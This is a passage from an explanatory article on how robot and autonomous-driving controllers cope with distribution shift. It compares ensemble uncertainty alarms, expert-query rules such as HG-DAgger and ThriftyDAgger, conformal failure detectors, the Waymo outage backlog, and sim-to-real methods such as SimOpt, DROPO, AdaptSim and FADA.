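| Ensemble, average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic rating | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The three ensemble planners differ only in how they combine the models' ratings. On roundabouts, the planner that followed the most optimistic model succeeded 6% of the time, while the one that followed the most pessimistic model succeeded 42% of the time. An ensemble evidently doesn't help unless the planner takes the models' disagreement into account.

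The gain over the single model is clearest on roundabouts, with 21 successes against 10. On turns the gap is 13 percentage points, but the reported standard errors are 14 and 11 points. The runs also repeat a few routes, only five of which include roundabouts. The best planner still failed in more than half of its roundabout runs, so caution does not replace learning the manoeuvre.

Filos and colleagues write that two earlier methods score "almost 0%" on roundabouts, but their results table gives 8% and 20%. The controller that received the exact state of the scene failed every roundabout run and scored at most 5% on turns and hills. It scored 65% in the busy town, so it struggled more with road layouts than with traffic.

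They also tested the planners on recorded human drives in Boston and Singapore. The worst-case plan ended about 9% closer to the human driver's endpoint than the single-model plan did. This was an open-loop test, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the test drives differed from the training drives.

### AdaRIP

AdaRIP, the adaptive version, adds a rule for when to ask the expert. At each step, the program plans as before and computes the variance $u(y^*)$. If the variance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the program requests a plan from the expert, stores the scene with the expert's answer, updates the models and follows the expert's plan.

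For each planner, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and measured the planner's uncertainty four seconds earlier. They report that the ensemble's variance was a useful warning, while the score a single model assigned to its plan was not. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the planner had done worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose as it received more demonstrations.

However, the expert in these tests was the autopilot that had also supplied the training drives. It uses the simulator's exact state, responds immediately and does not suffer from fatigue. The experiment therefore shows that correct answers in the selected scenes help, but not that a person could supply them in time. AdaRIP's published algorithm has no step for handling late answers. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is prone to catastrophic forgetting and needs many examples, and they leave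 both problems to future work.

### Rare novelty and false alarms

Filos and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ so that the alarm misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous scenes. This doesn't limit how often the alarm goes off in harmless scenes, which matters a great deal when novel scenes are rare.

Suppose a car passes through 10,000 scenes, 10 of them novel, and its alarm goes off in 95% of the novel scenes and 1% of the familiar ones. On average, the alarm catches 9.5 novel scenes and raises 99.9 false alarms in the other 9,990, so the expert receives about 109 queries. If each query takes a minute, the expert spends about 11.5 minutes for every useful correction.

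In general, if a proportion $p$ of scenes is novel, the alarm catches a proportion $t$ of them and goes off in a proportion $f$ of the rest, the share of useful queries is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

In the example, 8.7% of queries are useful. For half to be useful, $f$ would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%, or one false alarm in roughly 1,050 familiar scenes.

Successful adaptation worsens the ratio of useful to needless queries, because $p$ falls as the controller learns the more common novelties. With one novel scene in 10,000 and the same alarm, the expert would still answer about 100 needless queries but only one useful one. Unless retraining also makes the networks agree more closely on familiar scenes, the number of needless queries for each useful one keeps rising.

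### Human-gated and robot-gated rules

One alternative to having a program call the expert (a robot-gated rule) is a human-gated rule, in which the expert watches and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. This avoids false alarms from a program, but in the example somebody has to watch all 10,000 scenes.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) trained a driving policy to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. A human expert decided when to take over and kept control until the car was safe again, and only these recoveries were added to the training data. In a short test on a real car among simulated obstacles, the policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained with ordinary DAgger collided once and left the road once, and one trained by imitation alone collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small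 to be statistically reliable.

Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to find a threshold for a possible robot-gated rule. They used an ensemble to measure the policy's uncertainty at each takeover, and set the threshold to the average over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the policy was nearly trained. In simulation, they then started the finished policy from similar positions close to parked cars. It collided about once every 1,650 metres where uncertainty was below the threshold and about once every 133 metres where it was above. A person's judgement of danger can thus supply a threshold that would be hard to choose in advance. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks in which the person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

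An earlier method, SafeDAgger, uses a robot-gated rule. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) train a second network to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert drives, and the scene is added to the training data. The expert was again a rule-based program, this time in a racing simulator. At first, a policy trained by imitation drove without crashing with the expert driving 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. These shares fell in later rounds, and after three rounds the policy could complete the test alone.

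But a difference in steering isn't always dangerous. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ThriftyDAgger* that a robot arm moving through empty space can differ a lot from the expert without harm, while a small error during a grasp can ruin the attempt. Their program requests the expert's help if either its novelty score or its risk score is too high. It measures novelty by the variance of an ensemble's actions, and risk with a network that estimates the chance of completing the task from the current state.

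The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of time steps, and the program places each threshold at the matching percentile of the scores so far. This determines roughly how many queries the program makes, but doesn't ensure that they catch the controller's mistakes. Because the percentiles are based on past conditions, sudden fog could push the scores for far more than 1% of time steps over the threshold.

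Hoque and colleagues compared the rules on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a cylinder:

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers per attempt in training | Human actions per attempt in training | Later successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Program | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
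| ThriftyDAgger | Program | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

Removing either the novelty score or the risk score cut ThriftyDAgger's successes from 73 to 49, so both contributed. ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest takeovers but the most human actions. If switching to the robot and back takes a person as long as $L$ actions, the average human time per attempt, measured in actions, is $0.88L+43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger and $1.49L+20.3$ for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger takes less time only if $L$ is above about 38, though this calculation leaves out the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching.

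The expert's time matters most when one person supervises several robots. In one study, ten participants each oversaw three simulated robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, 5.1 with HG-DAgger and 3.0 with SafeDAgger. Participants also played a card-matching game while they waited for requests, except with HG-DAgger, which left them no time for it. They found 33 pairs with ThriftyDAgger and about 18 with SafeDAgger, which interrupted them nearly three times as often.

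### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold based on missed failures requires examples of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. Several recent detectors instead use only successful runs and set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the rate of false alarms.

In the simplest version, engineers record $n$ successful runs and note the highest alarm score in each. To limit the false-alarm rate to $\alpha$, they set the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 99 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 95. If a new successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

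The guarantee doesn't depend on how the detector computes its scores, but it covers only false alarms. A threshold so high that the alarm never went off would satisfy it too. The guarantee also holds only for successful runs like those in the calibration set, whereas the alarm is meant to detect different conditions.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested how much this matters. Their threshold varies during a task because normal scores do. They compared nine ways of computing the score and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The most accurate scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, where guessing would give 50%.

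In simulation, thresholds set from ordinary runs still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm, but on a real two-armed robot they often didn't work in changed conditions. Most detectors did worse when the robot had to fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. At times they flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues suggest that these successes were slow and jerky enough to resemble failures. Recalibrating in the new conditions helped, but engineers can do this only once they know the conditions have changed and have collected successful runs there.

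Other detectors are designed to ignore harmless novelty, such as the black ceiling in McAllister and colleagues' example. The detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) raises an alarm only if the input is unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain, both over several steps. It measures familiarity using a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on data from successful runs. On unfamiliar inputs, the two networks' outputs diverge. It measures uncertainty by sampling many actions and checking how sharply they cluster. Simple variance would be misleading, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may have two very different but equally good plans. In five simulated and real settings, Römer and colleagues report earlier and more accurate warnings than previous methods gave.

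Requiring both of two alarms before querying the expert gives very different results from accepting either one. If each alarm catches 95% of novel scenes with 1% false alarms, and their errors are independent, requiring both in the earlier example would give about 10 queries, one of them unnecessary, and miss one novel scene in ten. Accepting either, as ThriftyDAgger does with its two scores, would give about 209 queries and miss almost no novel scenes. Real alarms share many of their errors, so the actual difference is smaller.

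The detector in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) flags anomalies with a conformal threshold, then passes them to a vision-language model, which discards those that don't threaten the task. This can remove many needless queries, but if the vision-language model fails to recognise a danger, the expert isn't asked about it.

### Models that agree and are wrong

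All these methods can miss a confident error. An ensemble's alarm measures disagreement, and models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. If $K$ models give the answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with average $\bar a$, and the right answer is $a^*$, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-a^*)^2=(\bar a-a^*)^2+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k-\bar a)^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared error. The alarm measures only the last term, the variance. The other term is the error the models share, which nobody can calculate without the right answer.

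The car with worn tyres needs 16 metres to stop. Three models trained on good tyres output gaps of 10.9, 11.0 and 11.1 metres, so the car stops about 5 metres too late. The models' variance is less than 0.01 even though their average squared error is about 25. A novelty detector that relies on single images can't detect the wear either.

Training each model on a different resample helps little. Each resample contains about 63% of the original recordings, so the models' data overlap heavily, and no resample contains a situation that the recordings lack. If the recordings include no roundabouts, all the models may give a high score to the same wrong turn at a roundabout. The worst-case planner will not reject that turn if even the lowest score is high.

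ThriftyDAgger's risk score covers part of this gap. Hoque and colleagues added it because a robot often fails in familiar states that require precision, such as when the ring is wedged against the cylinder. But they trust the score only near states it was trained on, so both scores can miss an unfamiliar situation if the ensemble members happen to agree.

Detectors that use the recent past have a better chance of noticing worn tyres. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes an alarm that scores a short history of observations and commands against normal successful runs. A similar alarm in a car could respond when braking slows the car less than usual, if an earlier stop was hard enough to reveal the wear.

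A human-gated rule can catch confident errors because it doesn't depend on the controller's uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues note that the person also has information that the policy lacks. A driver who feels the car slide can take over even if the networks' outputs all agree. The system can also send the expert a small random sample of scenes that triggered no alarm. This requires more queries, and a rare error may take a long time to turn up, but it can reveal mistakes that any threshold on disagreement would miss.

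### The San Francisco power cut

The calculations so far treat queries as independent, but in a fleet, one unusual event can make many cars ask at once. This happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. Human "fleet response" agents answer these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). On the day of the San Francisco power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Mijares Torres (2025),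 in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service in the area and told the cars to pull over.

Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each with a question every two hours, and three assistants who can each answer 120 questions an hour. The fleet produces about 250 questions an hour, and the assistants can handle 360. If the questions arise independently, the hourly number typically varies by only about 16, so the assistants rarely fall behind. Then a power cut gives every car a new question after ten minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 360 an hour, so each car gets an answer every 83 minutes on average and spends 73 of those minutes waiting.

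The order of the answers also matters. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles each car separately may clear one that still can't move because another is in front of it.

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It doesn't say how many of the answers changed what a car did. If the cars would nearly always have crossed correctly without asking, most of the queries were needless, as in the base-rate example, but here they all arrived within hours.

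Remote confirmation also differs from online adaptation. As in the school bus incident in Austin, the assistant's answer doesn't change the controller's parameters, so the next car at the same junction may send the same request. Retraining could in principle apply one answer to the whole fleet, but it would have shortened the queue that day only if Waymo could have trained, tested and installed a new policy within hours.

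Waymo then began a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company doesn't say whether the update includes a retrained network. If it works as intended, the cars will send fewer queries in the next power cut, but they may also cross some junctions without a query when they should have waited.

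## The three responses compared on the same shifts

The table lists what each response does, what it needs and how it can fail under each of the three shifts from the earlier car examples.

| Shift | Domain randomisation | Domain adaptation | Online adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Trains in many densities of simulated haze. Needs a simulator that renders fog well. Fails in fog thicker than any in training. | Matches foggy images to clear ones. Needs recordings in fog, or a projector that copes with it. Fails when the clear version leaves out a hidden obstacle. | Learns from a driver who takes over in fog. Needs a driver on hand while the fog lasts. Fails when the driver can't see either. |
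| Worn tyres | Trains with many values of friction. Needs a memory, and a stop hard enough to reveal the wear. Fails if that stop is an emergency. | Has no images to correct, but can relearn how commands relate to movements. Needs recordings of the worn car. Fails when the tyres run out of grip. | Learns from a driver who brakes earlier. Needs a policy that can tell worn tyres from good ones. Fails by averaging the old and new braking distances. |
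| First roundabout | Trains on roundabouts if the road generator produces them. Needs an engineer who has thought of them. Fails otherwise, however wide the ranges. | Treats the roundabout as the nearest familiar junction. Needs a familiar scene with the same manoeuvre, and there is none. Fails by turning the wrong way with confidence. | Learns from a driver who goes round correctly. Needs a request for help before the car enters. Fails if the models agree on a wrong turn. |

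Structural shifts are the hardest for domain randomisation, but the table lists it as a possible response to the roundabout because road layout can be randomised, just like friction. Whether this helps depends on how the generator builds its roads. If it draws three to five arms for each junction, meeting at random angles, with lanes of random width, it will produce many different junctions but no roundabouts, because no setting puts an island in the middle. An engineer who thinks of roundabouts can add them, and the policy can then practise them as often as it needs to, but it still won't practise manoeuvres that the engineer didn't foresee.

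Domain adaptation can help with worn tyres even though the camera images don't change, because it can also adapt the link between commands and movements, as the inverse-dynamics task did for the robot arm of Hansen and colleagues. From recordings of the worn car, a network could learn to press the brake a little harder for the same effect. This works while the tyres have grip left. In an emergency stop they are already using all of it, and braking harder won't stop the car in 11 metres if it needs 16. The car has to change its plan and leave a longer gap.

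Expert feedback can be wasteful in fog, even though it looks like the safest response. Fog alters every image, so an alarm that responds to unfamiliar images may go off continuously. At one decision per second, an hour of fog could produce 3,600 requests for feedback, nearly all of them about steering that the controller already learned in clear weather. It hasn't learned to slow down. An expert driver can teach that but, like the camera, can't see a broken-down car beyond the visible range.

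### What each response costs, and who pays

| Cost | Domain randomisation | Adaptation during training | Run-time projection | Online adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator and computing | High: an adjustable simulator and up to thousands of years of simulated experience | Moderate: simulated examples and a network to align or translate them | Moderate: a projector, but no retraining of the policy | Low at first, then retraining after each batch of corrections |
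| Unlabelled real data | None in principle, some in practice to choose the ranges | A new set for each new domain | Often none | None beyond what the controller records in use |
| Expert time | No corrections, but days to months of engineering | Little, or some demonstrations for co-training | None, unless an alarm calls somebody | High, and needed again for each new shift |
| Delay in use | Negligible | Negligible | From one extra network pass to about two seconds | The wait for an answer, which can grow to minutes in a backlog |
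| Risk while learning | None outside the simulator | Low, as a person can drive during the recordings | None while the projector trains | The controller meets new situations before it can handle them |
| Warning before failure | None | None | Sometimes, from a distance alarm or varying samples | Sometimes, from disagreement among models |

The developer does the work of randomisation before the first car goes into service, and can then copy the finished policy to more cars with almost no extra work. Projection adds a small amount of computation to each decision a car makes. Online adaptation takes little work at the start, but the driver has to be attentive whenever a new kind of shift appears, and other people on the road bear part of the risk until the controller has learned.

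The table's "none" for warnings applies to the basic methods. Engineers can also add an ensemble or a novelty detector to a randomised policy, but someone must then respond to the warnings, so the policy takes on some of the drawbacks of online adaptation.

Engineers who test on the robot to choose randomisation ranges could instead spend that time measuring friction and mass directly. Several studies compare these uses of real data.

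### Measuring a pendulum or widening the range

In the workshop submission *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) studied the question on a simulated pendulum. A second simulator with a hidden mass and rod length stood in for the real machine. An engineer's initial guess was 1 for both, while the true mass was 2 and the true rod length was 1.5.

The experiment independently varied the number of rollouts, or runs on the target pendulum, used for measurement and the width of the random range around the resulting estimates of mass and length. In each rollout a motor applied random torques, and a program then searched a grid of masses and lengths for the pair that best predicted the noisy speed readings. The random range varied from zero to 50% either side of the estimates. Five settings of each variable, with ten repetitions of each combination,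 gave 250 training runs.

The return is a negative cost, so values closer to zero are better:

| Rollouts spent on measurement | Range used in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: the initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | 50% either side of the guess, which misses the true mass | −764 |
| 0 | 0.3 to 3 for both quantities, which includes the true values | −749 |
| 5 | None: the estimate only | about −420 |
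| 10 | None: the estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | None: the estimate only | −337 |

Ten rollouts gave 98% of the improvement that fifty did. Once any measurements were available, adding a range around the estimate lowered the return, by 165 to 198 for the widest range. The wide range that contained the true pendulum's parameters did no better than the wrong initial guess, within experimental error.

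The estimates were still poor after 50 rollouts, with an average distance from the true values of 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. A rough estimate may have been good enough for control because different pairs of mass and length can make a pendulum move in much the same way.

The theory of Chen, Hu and colleagues, in which a policy trained over many worlds loses little in the real one, assumes that the policy has memory. Rizvi and Tomar describe a standard policy trained with soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and mention no memory, so their result need not contradict the theory. A policy without memory has to compromise, and Rizvi and Tomar explain that one policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Their experiment therefore compares measurement before training with a form of randomisation in which the policy has no means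 of measuring anything during use.

The training was also short for such a wide range. Each policy trained for 75,000 steps, which gives 375 draws of mass and length if training episodes lasted 200 steps, as the test episodes did. Only about four of those draws would be close to the real pendulum by the earlier rule, which requires both values to differ from the true ones by no more than 5% of the range's width. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge that wide ranges may need more training.

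Tests at other settings mostly gave the same ordering. Measurement needed about fifty rollouts to reach its best accuracy with noisier sensors, and about five with quieter ones. Widening the range did help a policy with no measurements when the true pendulum was much further from the initial guess.

The larger limitation is the choice of problem. Only two quantities were unknown, the measurements could identify them well enough, and the target pendulum followed the same equations as the fitted model. Rizvi and Tomar say their study provides no evidence for preferring measurement when the simulator lacks effects that the real machine has.

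### When no setting matches the real robot

Results from a real robot arm look quite different. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) gave the arm three tasks: reaching a point above a table, pushing a block to a target, and tilting a plate so that an object slides to a target. They calibrated the simulated arm against the real one and made educated guesses for quantities such as the friction of the objects. They trained some policies in this simulation, others with randomised physical parameters, and others in the same calibrated simulation with random forces on the arm and the objects at every step.

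The following results are for policies without memory:

| Training in simulation | Reaching, out of 21 | Pushing, out of 21 | Sliding, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated world only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Randomised parameters | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 |

Training on the best estimate alone worked best in the pendulum study but badly here, although every policy trained this way was perfect in simulation. Calibration had not removed enough of the reality gap, and some form of variety in training was necessary.

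Random forces can help even when the simulator has no parameter for an effect, because they widen the set of states that the policy practises in. A policy that has often recovered from small pushes can correct an arm that strays slightly, whether the cause is a sticky joint or a bad sensor reading. But the forces don't teach the policy the right response to a lasting change, such as a longer braking distance on worn tyres.

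The forces were also much easier to set up. They had 7 to 13 adjustable quantities and took a few hours to tune, while the full set of physical parameters had 31 to 67 and took several days. The study deliberately limited the amount of tuning, so it cannot show what a team with months to spend would achieve. The pushing policy with randomised parameters succeeded only 55% of the time even in simulation, so its poor real-world result was partly due to training rather than transfer.

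Memory didn't help in this study, which conflicts with the results for the puck-pushing arm and the robot hand. With randomised parameters, the policy with memory reached the target in only 3 of 21 trials. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policy to learn much about the physics, or that these networks needed more tuning. They also tested a method that estimates the physical parameters during use and passes them to the policy. Its estimates were off by 11 to 13% of the parameters' range. On the real arm, it never succeeded at reaching or sliding, and its pushing policy was too dangerous to test in full.

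Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *AdaptSim*, take a different approach to the same difficulty. If no setting reproduces the real robot, the setting that imitates it most closely need not produce the best policy. They therefore look for the distribution $\mathcal{E}$ of simulator settings whose policy earns the most reward in the real environment $E^r$:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} R\big(\pi^*_{\mathcal{E}};E^r\big),\qquad \pi^*_{\mathcal{E}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{E\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[R(\pi;E)\big].$$

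The second expression is ordinary domain randomisation over $\mathcal{E}$. The first chooses $\mathcal{E}$ based on results on the real robot. Trying many distributions on the robot would take too many trials, so a second network learns to adjust them beforehand, using simulated environments in place of the real one. It receives the current settings and a recording of the policy's attempt, then raises, lowers or keeps each setting. On the real robot, this network needs only a few attempts to adjust the settings.

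In one test, an arm had to push a bottle so that it slid to a target. The real bottles travelled different distances depending on their mass, an effect the simulator's idealised contact model did not predict. With 16 real pushes of the heavier bottle, AdaptSim scored about 0.83, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained only on the same number of real pushes scored 0.69, and a randomised policy fine-tuned on them scored 0.66. Both needed about 40 pushes to catch up. Fine-tuning on only four pushes made the randomised policy worse, lowering its score from 0.63 to 0.56.

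The simulator settings that produce the best policy can differ from the most accurate ones. In one test, a robot arm had to scoop thin slices of imitation cucumber off a table with a kitchen spatula. Ordinary system identification correctly modelled the slices as cylinders, but the resulting policy failed every time. AdaptSim selected rounded shapes, and its policy lifted the spatula later and succeeded 60% of the time. In a simulated pendulum task with true settings outside the training range, system identification also matched the motion more closely than AdaptSim but earned less reward.

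AdaptSim's advantage largely disappeared when the true settings lay inside the simulator's range. System identification scored slightly higher at pushing, 0.98 against 0.95, which is consistent with the pendulum study. Ren and colleagues averaged their real-robot results over only ten pushes or five scoops, and AdaptSim did no better than other methods with Brussels sprouts. AdaptSim also requires training many policies in simulation before any trials on the robot, so it reduces real trials but needs more computing.

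### Fitting the random ranges to real data

Other methods keep randomisation but use real data to decide what to randomise. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues introduced one of the best known, SimOpt, in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018). It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy in simulation on the current distribution of settings.
2. Run the policy on the real robot and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in simulation under many different settings, and measure how far each simulated run differs from the real one.
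4. Shift the distribution towards the settings with the smallest difference.

If $p_i$ is the distribution in round $i$, $\tau_\xi$ a simulated run with settings $\xi$, and $D$ the difference between two runs, the last step solves

$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{i+1}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i\big)\le\epsilon .$$

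The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. This divergence must be limited because the policy has trained only on the old distribution. Under very different settings, the policy might behave erratically, and its runs would no longer be a fair comparison.

BayRn, which Muratore and colleagues introduced in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), trains a policy on one distribution and records only the reward it earns on the real robot, without comparing motions. It fits a statistical model of how that reward depends on the distribution, then uses the model to choose which distribution to try next. BayRn has the same goal as AdaptSim but omits AdaptSim's practice in simulation. In the bottle-pushing test, Ren and colleagues found that a method of this type scored 0.65 after 24 real pushes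 and 0.80 after 48.

*DROPO* (2022), by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, uses existing recordings, such as a person's demonstrations, and sets the average and spread of each physical parameter to make the recorded movements most likely in simulation. The robot doesn't have to run unfinished policies.

*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROPO and DROID on four simulated walking robots. SimOpt and BayRn are "online" in the sense that they collect new data with each new policy. Unlike in "online adaptation", no expert makes corrections. DROPO and DROID are offline and use a fixed set of recordings. A second simulator stood in for reality, and each method had at most five runs of 200 steps, or about ten seconds of movement in total.

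SimOpt learned all four tasks within five runs when the simulators differed only in the values of some parameters. Its weakness is that each round relies on the previous round's policy. With noisy sensors, or when some parameters were fixed at values 20% too low, a bad intermediate policy for the humanoid produced misleading data and disrupted later rounds. Such a policy could also damage a real humanoid. BayRn did well on the simplest robot but fell short on tasks with eight or more unknown parameters.

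DROID failed in a different way. It replays the recorded commands in the simulator and compares the resulting motion with the recording, so if the simulated robot falls over halfway through, the rest of the comparison is meaningless. Errors build up during the replay, as they do with an imitating controller. DROPO limits this by repeatedly resetting the simulator to a recorded state. In the first two sets of tests, DROPO solved all the tasks from a single run of 200 steps and had the best overall results.

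However, DROPO needs the robot's complete state at each moment, which real sensors may not provide, and it took more tuning and computation than the others. Three of the benchmark's authors also developed DROPO. Setting a few parameters 20% too low is also a milder test than the missing physics that caused problems for the real robot arms.

For the car with worn tyres, offline and online methods both need a hard stop to detect the wear, as a policy with memory does. An offline method can only use a hard stop that is already in its recordings, while an online method has to brake hard using a policy trained for the wrong friction. Doing this on a test track removes much of the risk.

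### Retraining only the execution of a movement

Real data can also be used to adjust the policy instead of the simulator. FADA, the humanoid robot method from the ramp and laundry-basket tests described earlier, does this without a reward or an expert. Xie and colleagues divide the policy into two networks, a planner and an execution module. The planner predicts what the robot's own sensors should register over the next six time steps, about an eighth of a second, if the movement goes as intended. The execution module then chooses commands that should produce those readings.

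After about two minutes of recorded movement in the new conditions, the planner stays frozen and the execution module trains on

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert I(h_t,o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+6})-a_t\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is the execution module, $h_t$ the recent history, $o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+6}$ the sensor readings that followed, and $a_t$ the command the robot sent. The module can learn even from recordings of poor performance. Suppose a command of strength 10 used to lift a leg by 5 cm but lifts it by only 4 cm under a heavy load. The attempt falls short of the plan, but it is a correct example of how to lift a loaded leg by 4 cm. If the lift is proportional to the command's strength, the module learns that 5 cm now takes a strength of 12.5.

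FADA falls between the categories. Its parameters change in response to data collected during use, and the robot's physical response provides new information about which command is right. But nobody provides a correct action, and the method can only restore movements that the planner already specifies.

A test with a simulated arm supports the division into two networks. The arm had trained with loads of up to 1.5 kg and then carried 5 kg. The planner predicted the joint angles almost as accurately as without a load, with an error of 0.052 radians instead of 0.049. Retraining the execution module reduced the error in the arm's tip position by about 24% on average across the loads tested.

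In three further tests, real humanoid robots carried groceries between poles, performed kung fu movements on soft mats, and walked in a circle with a weight on one arm. On average, retraining lowered the policy's tracking error by 27% and left it 16% below that of a conventional policy that uses only its recent history. Each result is an average of five trials.

The results depended on how much of the network was retrained. Updating the module through a small set of added parameters reduced errors by 12 to 15% in three simulated tasks. Retraining all of the module's parameters on the same data raised errors by 10 to 29%, apparently because two minutes of data is too little for so many parameters. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned an undivided network to predict the robot's next sensor readings. It then controlled the robot less well in all five simulated tasks, even though the data came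 from the right conditions.

The method stops working when the robot fails too quickly. With 30 kg on its torso, a simulated humanoid fell so soon that the recordings contained little to learn from. A module retrained at 10 kg kept about 90% of its benefit at 5 and 15 kg, but less at loads further from 10 kg, so a robot whose load changes a great deal would need several recordings. Someone also has to catch a real robot when it falls, or repair it afterwards.

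For the car, FADA could correct for a brake pedal that needs more pressure than before. With the planner frozen, it could not learn to leave a longer gap on worn tyres or to go round a roundabout.

### Combining randomisation and adaptation

One system can combine randomisation and adaptation, but few studies measure how much each contributes. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) does so in part. Its robot navigates a university corridor with a single cheap camera, choosing whether to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

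Díez and Aznar trained an encoder to compress 45,225 varied simulated images into codes of 32 numbers, and a decoder to reconstruct each image from its code. They then froze the decoder and trained a copy of the encoder on 4,556 real images. Because the same decoder reconstructs both kinds of image, the codes for real images should resemble those for simulated ones. They enlarged the real set by changing the brightness of images, cropping them, and slightly altering their codes to generate new ones. They then trained a small classifier to choose the action from the code.

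| Training | Correct choices on 186 unaltered real images |
|---|---|
| Simulated images only | below 35% |
| Simulated and real images, without the enlarged real set | 47% |
| Simulated and real images, with the enlarged real set | 91% |
| Real images only | 67% |

Guessing among four equally common actions would give 25%, so variety in the simulator alone was not much better than guessing. Adaptation alone added little. Most of the gain came with the enlarged real set, which in effect applies randomisation to real images instead of simulated ones. The study did not test the method without variety in the simulated images or without the shared decoder, so it cannot show how much either contributed.

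On two larger sets of real images with altered brightness, contrast and colour, the combined method did worse than the network trained only on real images. It chose correctly 66% and 59% of the time, while the other network scored above 80% on both. The classifier in the combined system had also trained on 18,500 generated variants of real images, whereas the network trained only on real images had 186 labelled images.

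These scores count correct choices on single images, so they have the weakness of any open-loop test. Díez and Aznar also let the robot explore the corridor, where it avoided a column, a waste-paper bin and another robot, but they did not report a success rate over repeated runs or drive the robot with the other networks.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies runs all three responses on one task with equal budgets. The bottle-pushing test comes closest. A randomised policy, a fine-tuned one and several others got the same number of real pushes, but the test included neither image adaptation nor expert corrections to the arm. James and colleagues compared randomisation with image translation for grasping, again without an expert. Filos and colleagues tested expert feedback on unfamiliar roads, but did not compare it with a controller trained on randomised road layouts.

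Most of the direct comparisons change the physics, and none involves fog or a roundabout. The first table's fog and roundabout rows are therefore based on separate experiments and on argument, including the claim that randomisation could prepare a car for roundabouts if the generator produced them.

Equal budgets would be hard to define because a simulated hour, an hour of unlabelled recordings and an hour of a safety driver's attention cost very different amounts, and a collision during learning has no agreed price. One practical design would fix total spending, set a common limit on dangerous events, and report the results for each shift separately. An average over the shifts would hide important differences, because a controller that succeeds in every foggy run and no roundabout run would score the same as one that succeeds in half of each.
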